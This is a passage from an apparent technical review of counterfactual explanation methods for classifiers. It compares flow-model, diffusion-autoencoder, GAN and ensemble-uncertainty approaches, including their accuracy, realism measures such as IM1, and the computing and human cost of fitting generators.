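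This requires no training and no gradients, which are hard to use on text because words are discrete. The rewrites also tend to be fluent. But the filter only classifies the finished rewrite. The language model chooses the edits using what it has learned about spam in general, so it may remove the urgent tone, the link and the offer of money when the filter was responding only to the word "invoice". The rewrite would be valid and plausible, but it would mislead the reader about the filter.

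Undoing the edits one at a time and rerunning the filter after each helps with this problem. If undoing an edit doesn't change the result, that edit can be dropped, and the edits that remain are closer to the actual reason for the filter's decision. Each check requires another call to the filter, and the order of undoing can affect which edits remain. The user also has to write the prompt and decide how many attempts to pay for. A general language model may know too little about specialised text, such as notes written in one hospital's abbreviations, to produce a convincing rewrite.

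### Flow models

Several recent methods replace the diffusion model with a flow-matching model, whose network predicts the velocity at which a noisy image should move towards a clean one. The path from noise to image is straighter than in diffusion, so following it takes fewer steps.

Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, use such a model in latent space, with downloaded weights and no further training. They look at cases where the classifier's guidance u points partly against the velocity v. CLEAR splits u into a part parallel to v and a part perpendicular to it, then reduces only the parallel part:

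$$\hat{u} = u_\perp + (1 - \beta)\, u_\parallel, \qquad \beta = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{-\cos(u, v)}{0.5},\, 0,\, 1\right)$$

If the angle between u and v is 90 degrees or less, β is 0 and nothing changes. At 120 degrees or more, β is 1 and CLEAR removes all of the opposing part. On average, CLEAR kept between 83 and 89 per cent of the opposing part. For smiles in CelebA-HQ, keeping all of it raised the FID from 2.18 to 4.47, and removing all of it lowered the flip rate from 99.6 to 95.6 per cent. CLEAR also copies every pixel outside the edited region from the original image, so the autoencoder cannot alter the background.

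On 1,000 of these faces, CLEAR ran 2.5 times faster than MaskDiME and 58 times faster than DiME. Its FID of 2.18 was slightly better than MaskDiME's 2.51 and far better than DiME's 18.1. On sorrels and zebras, it flipped the classifier's decision for 99.9 per cent of the images with an FID of 24.3, better than MaskDiME but well behind RCSB. CLEAR also needed weights that matched the kind of image, since it used one flow model for faces and another for ImageNet.

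*FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) drops the gradual denoising. It adds noise to the image once and then edits the noisy image at that same level, up to 15 times. After each edit, a flow model predicts the clean image in one step, and the search stops when the classifier gives the target class a probability of at least 0.85. On CelebA-HQ, FiRe with 20 per cent noise flipped the classifier's decision for only 87.3 per cent of the faces, because too little of the image could change. With 40 per cent noise it flipped 99.9 per cent at an FID of 1.98, and with 80 per cent the FID rose to 12.6.

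FiRe produced 1,000 CelebA counterfactuals in 6.4 minutes, about three times as fast as MaskDiME and with nearly the same FID (0.69 against 0.71). It also did better at removing pacemakers from chest X-rays, with an FID of 17.4 against MaskDiME's 22.0. But there was no suitable flow model to download, so FiRe needed one trained for each dataset, which took 8.5 to 20.4 hours per model on four GPUs.

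*LeapFactual* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) works without the classifier's gradients. It trains a flow model on the latent codes of an existing VAE or GAN, along with the class that the classifier assigns to each one. Running the flow backwards with the current class removes information about that class from the code, and running it forwards with the target class then adds information about the target. The method does this in many small steps and checks the classifier's decision after each, so the code gradually changes class while features such as handwriting style stay much the same.

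On a version of MNIST, LeapFactual reached the target class for 98.7 per cent of the images, compared with 82.8 per cent for a gradient search through the same VAE. LeapFactual needs only labels, so it could also explain human annotators' judgments. Cao and colleagues simulated the annotators with a pretrained model that labelled faces as smiling or not. LeapFactual reached the target label for 70.6 per cent of the faces with 5 steps and 99.3 per cent with 20. The face generator was borrowed, but they had to train the flow on 20,000 labelled faces, and a different classifier would need a new flow.

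They also tested continuing the search beyond the classifier's boundary. They trained a classifier on a fifth of a collection of galaxy images, then added counterfactuals to its training data, labelled with their target class. Counterfactuals that stopped at the boundary lowered its accuracy from 81.1 to 79.7 per cent, while those that went further raised it to 82.4 per cent. The counterfactuals that went further evidently looked more like their target class, but they are less informative about where this particular classifier's boundary lies, which a refused loan applicant would need to know.

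### Diffusion autoencoders

The fastest recent method, DiDAE, searches neither pixels nor noise. It starts with a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data for many uses. In most of the experiments this is CLIP, which turns an image into a list of numbers that also reflects how people would describe it. DiDAE adds a diffusion model that can turn such a list back into an image, and a dictionary of directions in CLIP's space, each ideally standing for one concept. It then works as follows:

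1. Encode the image with CLIP, and find the noise from which the diffusion model would reproduce it.
2. Choose a direction and move the code along it, towards the target class, until it reaches the most extreme value found in real data.
3. Decode the new code with the same noise, so that pose and background stay roughly as they were.

DiDAE finds the direction of the target class by fitting a linear copy of the classifier in CLIP's space, so the edit is a single addition. The first version, in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026), found the noise with an approximate method that tended to smooth away detail. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* instead stores the noise for every step, so an unedited image is reconstructed exactly.

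On one A100 GPU, DiDAE produced about 14 counterfactuals of CelebA faces per second. FastDiME produced 1.5 per second, and DiME and SCE took around 50 seconds for each one. On tissue slides, DiDAE slowed to one every three seconds. It was also less reliable than SCE on faces: 58.9 per cent of its counterfactuals flipped the predictions of both the classifier and the surrogate, compared with 96.5 per cent of SCE's. Yet DiDAE's counterfactuals were more useful for repairing the hair-colour classifier. Retraining with them closed 35.5 per cent of the gap to perfect accuracy, averaged over the groups of hair colour and gender, compared with 23.4 per cent for SCE's.

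How much DiDAE can borrow depends on the images. For everyday photographs, the encoder, the dictionary and the diffusion decoder can all be downloaded, so users only have to fit the linear copy of the classifier, which takes little time. For tissue slides, the researchers had to fine-tune an existing diffusion model and train a dictionary.

The linear copy can also mispredict the classifier's output. One test used a classifier of fireboats and lifeboats for which the researchers had deliberately made jets of water a shortcut. Edits along one direction in the dictionary, automatically labelled "hertfordshire", flipped the linear copy for 309 images. After decoding, only 4 of these edits both flipped the real classifier and moved the image in the intended direction. For the water jet direction, 92 of 444 edits passed the same check. Even an edit that passes may change much of the image. On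 ImageNet, edits along a direction for railway tracks often rebuilt the whole scene instead of adding rails.

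## What it costs to fit and maintain a generator

A bank, hospital or factory that finds no suitable ready-made generator has to fit its own. Before it can produce the first explanation, it has to prepare the data, choose an architecture, train the generator, tune the settings and check the result. Afterwards it has to run the generator alongside the classifier, and refit the generator when the classifier or the data change.

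### Preparing the data and choosing an architecture

Large tables can cause problems before training starts. *Synthetic Tabular Generators Fail to Preserve Behavioral Fraud Patterns* (2026) describes fitting CTGAN to a dataset of online payments. CTGAN gives each category its own column of zeros and ones, and with the full dataset these columns used up the computer's memory, so the researchers trained CTGAN on a sample of 66,000 rows and excluded a group of columns. In another dataset, they replaced device identifiers and internet addresses with whole numbers, assigned in order of first appearance.

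Such shortcuts would also affect counterfactuals. A quarter of the payments in the sample were fraudulent, while the true share was about 3.5 per cent, so a generator fitted to the sample would overestimate how common fraud-like payments are. Numbering the devices puts them in a meaningless order, so a search might treat devices 12 and 13 as similar because their numbers are adjacent.

A simpler generator can avoid some of this work. In the same study, a Gaussian copula, which models each feature separately and then the correlations between them, handled every column. In *Prediction of Runtime Parameters of Parallel Chemistry Applications* (2026), fitting CTGAN took about 160 times as long as fitting a Gaussian copula, while generating data took about as long with either. A copula would be enough for the loan example, but it couldn't model which combinations of pixels make up a face.

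An architecture that suits one dataset may not suit another. In *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) fitted VAEs to three kinds of medical images. One design worked for brain scans and for pressure recordings of patients swallowing, but for chest X-rays they switched to another, which reconstructed the images better.

### Training and tuning

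Geiger and colleagues also fitted diffusion models to the same images. They wanted healthy versions of diseased images as reference points for Integrated Gradients, a method that measures how much each pixel contributes to a classifier's decision. All runs used a single L40S GPU.

| Images | Number in training set | VAE training | Diffusion training | VAE, per explanation | Diffusion, per explanation |
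|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swallowing pressure | 3,805 | 33 minutes | 11.4 hours | 2.44 s | 0.74 s |
| Chest X-rays | 10,675 | 65 minutes | 40.6 hours | 0.06 s | 0.09 s |
| Brain scans | 3,126 | 28 minutes | 12.5 hours | 2.15 s | 0.72 s |

The diffusion models took 21 to 37 times as long to train as the VAEs, even though their images were smaller (128 × 128 pixels rather than 512 × 512). The VAE method was slower per explanation on two of the datasets because it searches the latent space by following the classifier's gradient for up to 50 steps.

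Geiger and colleagues argue that the training time is spread over all later explanations, each of which takes at most about 2.5 seconds. The time training adds to each explanation therefore depends on how many are produced. Over the 80 swallowing recordings they evaluated, training adds 25 seconds per recording for the VAE and 8.5 minutes for the diffusion model.

Tuning multiplies the training time because each combination of settings tested needs its own training run. *Evaluating quality in synthetic data generation for large tabular health datasets* (2026) lists nine CTGAN settings to choose, including the batch size (8 to 2,048), the number of passes through the data (10 to 1,000), and learning rates (0.000001 to 0.1). Trying only two values of each setting in every combination would take 2⁹ = 512 training runs. In practice, programs test far fewer combinations.

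Wang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving EHR Transformation with Mathematical Guarantees*, fitted CTGAN to records of 30,000 to 50,000 intensive-care stays. Training took hours on a single GPU, and they report that acceptable results typically require several rounds of tuning. *HyperNSDE* (2026), a generator of clinical records, needed about 11 hours on one V100 GPU, so ten tuning runs of that length would take more than four days. Both studies generated whole synthetic datasets, whereas a counterfactual generator only has to produce realistic records close to a given person's, so it may need less tuning.

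### Checking and running the generator

A generator can reach a low training loss without learning the whole dataset. In the study by Wang and colleagues, CTGAN showed mode collapse for some laboratory values and cut off the extremes of their distributions. A search through such a generator could not reach records like those of patients with extreme values, whose classifications may most need explaining.

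Wang and colleagues tested how much such faults matter with the same kind of check that Jiang and colleagues used. They trained a new model on generated records to predict how long real patients stay in intensive care. The model trained on CTGAN's records had an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.65, compared with about 0.70 for a model trained on real records (guessing gets 0.5). Wang and colleagues were comparing CTGAN with their own method, so they may not have got the best possible results from CTGAN.

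Geiger and colleagues measured how far their generated images were from healthy ones, using a version of FID based on the classifier's own features. For swallowing, the distance fell from 1,038 for the original diseased images to 443 with the VAE and 599 with the diffusion model. For chest X-rays it fell from 414 to 388 and 348 respectively, and for brain scans from 1,240 to 291 and 814. The diffusion model took much longer to train but did better only on chest X-rays. The measure may favour the VAE, though, because the VAE method searches with the same classifier that supplies the features, while their diffusion method does not use the classifier.

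They also found that the changes fell mainly inside the diseased areas for both methods on all three datasets. Checking this requires somebody to have outlined the diseased areas by hand.

Once the generator passes its checks, it has to be available whenever a user wants an explanation. At four bytes per parameter, C3LT's networks take up 1.9 gigabytes and CounterFlow's about 0.16. Somebody also has to store each version of the generator with its matching data preparation, since a generator that receives income on the wrong scale will return meaningless explanations.

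### The break-even point

Suppose that a search without a generator takes t_s seconds per explanation, a generator takes t_g, and fitting the generator takes F. Then N explanations take N t_s seconds by search and F + N t_g with the generator. The two totals are equal at

$$N^* = \frac{F}{t_s - t_g}$$

In an example with invented numbers, training the generator takes 2,700 seconds, finding an explanation by search takes 3 seconds, and generating one takes 0.1 seconds. The generator then saves time overall only after about 931 explanations (2,700/2.9). If tuning takes 20 training runs instead of one, that number rises to about 18,600.

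The formula holds only if every output is usable. If only a share s of the outputs is usable and a search replaces the rest, each explanation takes t_g + (1 − s) t_s on average, and the break-even point becomes F/(s t_s − t_g). With s = 0.8, the break-even point rises from 931 explanations to 1,174.

Alavi, Shojaeinasab and colleagues (2026) report figures from a comparison of a GAN with Wachter's search in *Generating Bearing Vibration Signals at User-Specified Fault Probabilities*. Their classifier uses a vibration signal to estimate the probability that a machine's bearing is faulty. They used each method to change real signals until the estimate reached 25, 50 or 75 per cent. The GAN learns what change to make to the signal. Because the target is a probability, some results don't change the predicted class, but producing them takes the same work as producing a counterfactual.

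Each method generated 500 signals per target on an A100 GPU. An output counts as usable here if the estimate is within 5 percentage points of the target, and the search always met this criterion. The break-even points are calculated from the reported figures, ignoring the GAN's generation time, which is a fraction of a second.

| Dataset and target | GAN training | Search, per signal | Usable GAN outputs | Break-even, if all outputs were usable | Break-even, with searches for the rest |
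|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case Western, 25% | 44 minutes | 25.6 s | 42% | 102 | 242 |
| Case Western, 50% | 47 minutes | 13.8 s | 53% | 203 | 381 |
| Case Western, 75% | 44 minutes | 15.3 s | 68% | 173 | 256 |
| Paderborn, 25% | 64 minutes | 9.9 s | 62% | 384 | 615 |
| Paderborn, 50% | 77 minutes | 9.7 s | 49% | 479 | 971 |
| Paderborn, 75% | 84 minutes | 9.2 s | 64% | 548 | 856 |

For 500 signals, the GAN took less total time than the search in five of the six cases. When the total includes searches to replace the GAN's unusable outputs, it takes less time in only three. For 100 signals, the search would take less time in all six cases.

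Alavi and colleagues trained a separate GAN for each target, which took six hours in total, and they note that any change of settings requires retraining. The search can switch to a new target immediately. The search was unusually slow here because the classifier averages ten networks, all of which have to run at every step. A single network would speed up both the search and GAN training, so it is hard to say which way the break-even point would move.

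The extra training did not clearly make the signals more realistic either. The GAN changed the signals about twice as much as the search did and altered their frequencies more, although it kept their roughness closer to the original. Alavi and colleagues did not directly test whether the signals resembled those from real bearings, and they warn that signals with an estimate of 50 per cent may be closer to adversarial examples than to real borderline faults.

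The break-even point also depends on which search the generator replaces. The bike-sharing GAN that Gajcin and colleagues trained for about 16 hours breaks even after some 300 explanations against their tree search, but only after about 1,650 against their fastest evolutionary search. When both methods need a generator, the time to recover is only the difference between their training times. For Geiger and colleagues' swallowing recordings, the diffusion model is 1.7 seconds faster per explanation than the VAE but takes almost 11 hours longer to train, so it breaks even after about 23,000 explanations. For chest X-rays, the diffusion model never breaks even, because it is slower both to train and to generate explanations.

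Li, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues (2026) observed the same effect across 13 datasets in *Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning*. They fit an autoencoder and then train a policy, a network that turns the latent code of a time series into the latent code of a counterfactual. The policy's reward is 1 if the classifier gives the decoded series the target class and 0 otherwise. On small datasets, with 28 to 150 series to explain, training made up most of the total time, and four search methods could be faster. On the largest datasets, with about 1,300 to 2,850 series, the policy took the least total time.

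That total includes training the policy but not the autoencoder. Li and colleagues fitted autoencoders in four sizes for each dataset, 52 in all. One of the competing searches also uses an autoencoder, so leaving out this training does not always favour the policy.

Training happens before anyone asks for an explanation, so it matters when the time is spent as well as how much is spent in total. A factory might accept a longer total time to spare an engineer a 26-second wait during an inspection, but the extra time would not be justified for overnight reports.

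### When the classifier or the data change

A VAE fitted to the data alone, as in REVISE, does not depend on the classifier, so the bank can keep it after retraining the classifier on the same data. The search then uses the new classifier's gradient and checks that each new counterfactual is valid under the new classifier.

A GAN trained through the old classifier has learned where that classifier changed its decisions, and it may still work if the new classifier behaves similarly. The bank can check this with little work by generating counterfactuals for a sample of applicants and measuring the flip rate. It needs to retrain the GAN only if the rate has fallen too far. A VAE trained on the classifier's predicted labels, as in LAPACE, has a similar problem. With Li and colleagues' method, the bank can keep the autoencoder when the classifier changes but may need to retrain the policy.

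This matters most when the classifier changes often. In the example with a break-even point of 931 explanations, a bank that retrains both models every month needs more than 931 explanations a month to benefit from the generator. If the VAE lasts a year, the bank needs that many per year, assuming the same fitting time and time saved per explanation.

Data drift, a gradual change in the records themselves, affects the VAE too. Suppose the correlation between income and savings in the loan example falls from 0.9 to 0.5. PPCEF requires a counterfactual to be at least as typical as the median applicant. The nearest point that meets this condition was 0.58 away and is now 0.45 away, because higher income with lower savings has become a more common combination. A normalizing flow fitted to the old data would still require a change of 0.58, about 30 per cent more than necessary. The flip rate would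 stay the same because the bank's classifier has not changed, so the bank would notice the problem only if it monitored plausibility as well as validity.

Adding a feature to the table means retraining the classifier and refitting almost any kind of generator. If the bank starts to record how long applicants have held their jobs, the old VAE has no input or output for that number. The bank could keep that number fixed for each applicant and generate the other features as before, but the VAE could then generate incomes that are unrealistic for someone who started work last month.

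A refit should usually take less work than the first fit, because the architecture and settings are already known. Tan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity*, describe a partial refit. They first train their generator, DensityFlow, together with a stand-in for the classifier for 800 passes through the data. To adapt it to other classifiers, they use those classifiers to label some of the generator's outputs, correct the stand-in, and train both for only 20 more passes.

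They tested this on seven classifiers, including decision-tree ensembles and neural networks. The adaptation raised the average flip rate from 77 to 90 per cent on *Adult*, the income dataset, and from 53 to 66 per cent on a dataset of blood donors. On two other datasets it gained only 2 to 3 percentage points. A short refit can help considerably, but on average a third of the blood-donor counterfactuals still failed. Finding the original settings took more work, because Tan and colleagues chose two of the loss weights from a grid of nine combinations.

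### Explanations meant to outlast retraining

Even a generator that survives retraining does not protect explanations already issued. An applicant who spends a year reaching the recommended income may find that a new classifier still refuses the loan. AVCG, the amortised generator by Duell and colleagues, addresses both problems by training against many plausible classifiers at once. For each input x and target class y′, it minimises

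$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[-\log p_\theta(y' \mid G(x, y', z))\big] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(z \mid x, y') \,\Vert\, p(z)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[d(G(x, y', z), x)\big]$$

The encoder q supplies a random latent code z, which the generator G turns into a counterfactual. The first term averages the classification loss over classifiers with different weights θ. The second keeps the codes close to a simple distribution p(z), as in a VAE, and the third penalises the counterfactual's distance from the original.

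Duell and colleagues switch off random parts of a single network to obtain the classifiers without training each one. One version of AVCG draws new random variants throughout training. The other uses a fixed set of variants whose loss on held-out data is within a chosen margin of the best. Each training example involves 50 variants and 5 latent codes, so training needs many more classifier calls than training a GAN with one fixed classifier.

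Averaging over classifiers permits a limited guarantee. Suppose that the plausible classifiers give a counterfactual an average probability of 0.95 for the target class, with a variance of 0.002, the value that Duell and colleagues measured on *Adult*. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that a new classifier from the same distribution puts the probability at 0.5 or lower is at most

$$\frac{0.002}{(0.95 - 0.5)^2} \approx 0.01$$

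The guarantee covers only classifiers from that distribution. A classifier retrained after the data have drifted may be outside it.

Duell and colleagues tested the counterfactuals on five newly trained networks. On four tabular datasets, nearly all of AVCG's counterfactuals stayed valid. On *Spambase*, a dataset of emails, 53 to 77 per cent of those from three search methods did. AVCG's rates were lower on images. On MNIST, 89 per cent stayed valid with new random variants and 48 to 82 per cent with fixed variants, depending on the margin. On CIFAR-10, the rates were 77 per cent and, again depending on the margin, 32 to 51 per cent. The new networks had learned from the same data distribution, so the test shows robustness to retraining but does not show whether the counterfactuals are robust to drift.

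The results for *Adult* may also have a less welcome explanation, which is that the generator gave nearly everyone the same typical record. That would explain why small changes to the input had practically no effect on the counterfactual, why repeated outputs for the same person hardly varied, and why all the counterfactuals were almost equally far from the target class's records on average. Such a record would probably also remain valid under any reasonable classifier. The distance between each counterfactual and its original input would help to settle the question, but Duell and colleagues do not report it.

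### Software and unreported work

Software libraries reduce the programming needed, but the generative model still has to be fitted. Alibi, a Python library, includes Van Looveren and Klaise's prototype method, for which the user must either supply a trained encoder or use search trees over real records. Alibi's amortised method, which uses reinforcement learning, requires a trained autoencoder. CARLA, a library for comparing counterfactual methods, can train the VAE for REVISE or C-CHVAE itself, but the user still chooses the size of the network and the length of training. Users of either library also depend on its maintainers to keep it compatible with new versions of the underlying software.

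Published run times often leave out the time needed to fit the generator. Duell and colleagues' comparison tables list about a millisecond per counterfactual for AVCG but no training time, and CounteRGAN's 300-fold speedup over a gradient search also excludes training. These figures are useful to someone who already has the generator, but they don't show whether fitting one is worthwhile.

There is even less evidence on how much human work generators require. *HyperNSDE* tested one competing generator only on simulated data, partly because that generator needed "substantial dataset-specific manual configuration". The paper does not report how many hours the configuration would have taken.

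Even a little human work can cost more than the computing. Suppose, again with invented prices, that a GPU costs £2 an hour and an engineer £400 a day. In the example with 2,700 seconds of training, the training costs £1.50, and each generated explanation saves 2.9 seconds of GPU time, or about 0.16 pence. If fitting the generator also takes the engineer one day, the break-even point rises from 931 explanations to about 249,000.

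## Using the classifier's uncertainty instead of a generator

A search without a generator still needs to measure how realistic a candidate is. Schut and colleagues use the classifier's uncertainty for this. Their classifier is an ensemble, which averages the outputs of several networks trained separately on the same task. Those outputs should be similar when an input resembles the training data and differ otherwise. The search therefore looks for an input that the whole ensemble confidently assigns to the target class.

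### Two kinds of uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. Many functions fit a limited set of training records, and they can differ widely in regions with no records. More data from those regions would reduce this uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data. If two applicants have the same income and savings but only one repays, a classifier that uses only those two features can't reliably predict whether the next such applicant will repay, however many records it is trained on.

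Schut and colleagues want counterfactuals to be realistic and unambiguous. If the goal is to turn a handwritten 9 into a 4, an unrealistic counterfactual doesn't look like a normal 4, and an ambiguous one could be either digit. Low epistemic uncertainty suggests that the image is close to the training data, and so realistic. Low aleatoric uncertainty suggests that it lies well inside one class, and so is unambiguous.

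Delaney, Greene and Keane (2021), in *Uncertainty Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Detection for Counterfactual Explanations*, split the variance of a prediction into these two parts. For an ensemble of M networks, where p_m is network m's probability for the target class and p̄ is the average, the split becomes

$$\bar{p}(1-\bar{p}) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (p_m - \bar{p})^2}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m(1-p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

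Suppose one network gives the target class a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.01. The average is 0.5 and the total variance is 0.25, of which 0.24 comes from the networks' disagreement. If both networks give 0.5, the total variance is still 0.25, but all of it is aleatoric.

### From Bayes' rule to a single loss

By Bayes' rule, the plausibility of a counterfactual depends on p(y′ | x′) and p(x′), but the classifier estimates only the first. Schut and colleagues replace p(x′) with epistemic uncertainty, because this uncertainty should be low where training data are common and high where they are rare. This gives at most a ranking of candidates, not a density like the one from a normalizing flow.

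To measure both kinds of uncertainty at once, they use the predictive entropy of the averaged output:

$$h(x') = -\sum_{y} \bar{p}(y \mid x') \log \bar{p}(y \mid x')$$

The entropy is zero when the ensemble gives one class a probability of 1, and largest when all classes are equally likely. Schut and colleagues prove that the entropy would be redundant as a penalty in a loss like Wachter's, where it would replace the distance from the original input. The classification loss is the cross-entropy, −log p̄(y′ | x′), which falls to its minimum of zero when the target class has a probability of 1. Every other class then has a probability of 0, so the entropy is also at its minimum. A search that minimises cross-entropy therefore minimises entropy as well, and the objective reduces to the classification loss, with no λ to tune.

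The converse is false, because the entropy is also zero when the ensemble is certain of the wrong class. A real network never quite reaches a probability of 1, so the search stops at a threshold, which Schut and colleagues set at 0.99. For ten classes, the entropy at that threshold is at most 0.08, compared with a possible maximum of 2.30.

### Why one network is not enough

The proof does not use the ensemble, so it also applies to a single network, even an overconfident one. In that case, the objective is the same as that of a targeted adversarial attack. Delaney and colleagues trained a network on MNIST digits and tested it on pictures of clothing. It often classified a shirt as an 8 with about 99 per cent confidence. The entropy of such a prediction is as low as for a perfect 8, so low entropy is evidence of realism only if the classifier becomes uncertain on unfamiliar inputs.

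An ensemble can do this because it reaches the threshold only when all its networks agree on the target class. If 50 networks give that class an average probability of 0.99, their shortfalls from 1 add up to 0.5, so each must give it at least 0.5. An adversarial pattern that exploits a quirk of one network is less likely to fool all 50, though adversarial examples often transfer between networks.

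Schut and colleagues tested whether their uncertainty estimates could be used to distinguish real breast cancer records from random numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The entropy of a single ordinary network couldn't separate them. An ensemble of 50 networks with adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, separated them clearly. Because the comparison changed both the number of networks and the training method, it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the ensemble.

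The classifiers also have to disagree about the right features. In the loan example, suppose the scores of two classifiers average to the original score of 2a − b, and the search looks for the nearest applicant who scores at least 1 on both classifiers.

| Classifiers | Counterfactual (a, b) | Distance from applicant | Squared Mahalanobis distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a − b alone | (−0.2, −1.4) | 0.89 | 7.87 |
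| 3a − 2b and a | (1, −1) | 2.00 | 20 |
| 4a − 3b and b | (1, 1) | 2.83 | 1.05 |

In each ensemble, the two classifiers give the same predictions for applicants with a = b, who are typical, and different predictions for the others. In the first ensemble, neither classifier's score rises with savings, so nothing penalises the combination of high income and low savings, and the counterfactual is far less realistic than the single classifier's. In the second, one classifier's score falls as savings increase and the other's rises, so the applicant can score well on both only by raising income and savings together.

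With linear classifiers like these, more training data would shrink the disagreement everywhere, even though customers such as (1, −1) would remain just as rare. Neural networks are more flexible, and their predictions can still differ in regions without data, but this isn't guaranteed.

### When confidence and realism conflict

Dropping every term except the classification loss also changes which counterfactual counts as best. Suppose the loan score is the log-odds that an applicant repays. By Bayes' rule, the most plausible repaying applicant is then at about (0.41, 0.30), where the classifier puts the chance of repaying at only 63 per cent. The search has to continue until that chance reaches 99 per cent, a score of 4.6. The least unusual applicant with that score is at about (3.6, 2.6), and only about 1 applicant in 1,900 lies farther from the centre.

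An accurate classifier of handwritten digits classifies most real images with near certainty, so a threshold of 0.99 rules out few of them. Loan repayment is much harder to predict, so a counterfactual can't be both typical of real applicants and classified with near certainty. A bank could lower the threshold, but it would then have to choose the value itself, much as users of other methods have to choose the weights in the loss.

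### Changing one feature at a time

The objective contains no distance from the original input, so Schut and colleagues keep the change small through the search procedure. They adapt the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), an adversarial attack that changes the most influential feature at each step. Their version works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss, averaged over the networks, with respect to every feature.
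2. Select the feature with the largest gradient, skipping any that have already changed the maximum number of times.
3. Move that feature by a fixed amount δ in the direction that lowers the loss, and keep it within its permitted range.
4. Repeat until the average probability of the target class reaches the threshold or the steps run out.

On MNIST, δ is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and each of the 784 pixels can change up to five times, for a limit of 3,920 steps. Users can also lock features that a person cannot change, such as the location of a house.

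Averaging the networks' losses penalises disagreement more than taking the loss of their average output. If two networks give the target class probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the average loss is 2.31. If both give 0.5, the average loss is 0.69. The loss of the averaged output is 0.69 in both cases.

With L as the average loss, the update in step 3 is

$$x'_i \leftarrow x'_i - \delta\, \operatorname{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial x'_i}\right)$$

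Both the published pseudocode and the longer version in the appendix have a plus sign here, which is almost certainly a misprint. The gradient points towards a higher loss, so a plus sign would move the input away from the target class. The independent Julia implementation described in JuliaTrustworthyAI's *Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* treats the step as a form of gradient descent. The pseudocode also selects the largest signed gradient, but a search that both adds and removes ink needs the largest absolute value.

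In the loan example, the ensemble changes the route the search takes. With the single score 2a − b, the gradient for income is always twice as large as the one for savings, so the search raises only income. With the classifiers 4a − 3b and b and steps of 0.2, its first four steps raise income. The first classifier is then fairly confident and the second is not, so the search raises savings, then alternates between income and savings.

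### Measuring realism with autoencoders

Schut and colleagues judged realism with IM1, the error ratio that Van Looveren and Klaise had used to compare versions of their prototype method. Van Looveren and Klaise also proposed a second measure, IM2. For an original class y and a target class y′, the two are

$$\mathrm{IM1} = \frac{\lVert x' - \mathrm{AE}_{y'}(x') \rVert_2^2}{\lVert x' - \mathrm{AE}_{y}(x') \rVert_2^2 + \epsilon}, \qquad \mathrm{IM2} = \frac{\lVert \mathrm{AE}_{y'}(x') - \mathrm{AE}(x') \rVert_2^2}{\lVert x' \rVert_1 + \epsilon}$$

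AE_y is an autoencoder trained only on class y, AE is trained on all classes, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Lower is better for both IM1 and IM2. IM2 is low if the target class's autoencoder and the general one produce similar reconstructions.

Schut and colleagues rejected IM2 after a test with autoencoders trained on MNIST. They computed both measures for real digits of the target class, which are ideal counterfactuals, and for random images from EMNIST, a related dataset that includes handwritten letters. IM1 differed significantly between the two groups, but IM2 did not. *Preserving Causal Constraints in Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2019) points out another problem, which is that IM2 divides by the size of the counterfactual. An image with more white pixels can therefore score better without being more realistic.

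IM1 can also mislead because it is a ratio. A clean image with reconstruction errors of 2.0 and 2.2 has an IM1 of 0.91, while a distorted one with errors of 50 and 60 has a better score of 0.83. Reporting both errors separately would reveal such cases. *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (2021) compared three methods and found that on more complex datasets, the differences in their IM1 and IM2 scores were close to statistically insignificant.

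The method needs autoencoders only for evaluation. Anyone who uses IM1 to choose the settings has to train one for each class, so some of the fitting work remains during development.

### Results against the prototype method

The comparison covers MNIST, a breast cancer dataset and the Boston housing dataset, where the task is to predict whether a suburb's median house price is above or below the middle of the range. The ensembles had 50 networks for MNIST and 20 for the other two datasets. Schut and colleagues generated counterfactuals for 100 test points and repeated this with 10 random seeds. They measured the size of each change as the sum of the absolute differences between features. Lower is better for both measures.

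| Dataset | Method | IM1 | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | JSMA attack | 1.11 | 14.4 |
| | Prototypes | 1.12 | 47.7 |
| | Ensemble | 0.98 | 38.3 |
| Breast cancer | JSMA attack | 1.06 | 1.23 |
| | Prototypes | 2.81 | 1.27 |
| | Ensemble | 0.89 | 2.57 |
| Boston housing | JSMA attack | 1.50 | 0.72 |
| | Prototypes | 2.55 | 0.73 |
| | Ensemble | 0.85 | 1.47 |

The ensemble had the best IM1 on all three datasets. On MNIST it also made smaller changes than the prototype method, but on the two tabular datasets its changes were about twice as large. Some of that distance probably comes from the threshold of 0.99, which pushes the counterfactual well past the decision boundary.

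The large differences in IM1 on the tabular datasets are weaker evidence than they look. On both datasets, Schut and colleagues ran the variant of the prototype method that uses real records instead of an autoencoder, so only the MNIST result compares their method with a generator. The prototype method also scored worse on these datasets than a plain adversarial attack, which suggests a problem with either the method or the measure. Van Looveren and Klaise had reported a ratio of 0.94 for the same variant on breast cancer data, close to the ensemble's 0.89. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the discrepancy, but could not reproduce the better result using the original software and settings, even when they repeated the test with 19 points, as in the original paper.

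The MNIST comparison is more convincing, although it was not quite even. The prototype method normally chooses its own target class, which is easier than reaching a random one, but the random choice left out especially difficult pairs, such as changing a 6 into a 2.

In further tests on MNIST, IM1 improved as the ensemble grew to about 10 networks and then levelled off, so most of the 50 networks added little. Adversarial training improved IM1 further but led to larger changes. Because the search changes single pixels, the strokes in the images are visibly rougher than in real handwriting.

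### DeDUCE needs only one network

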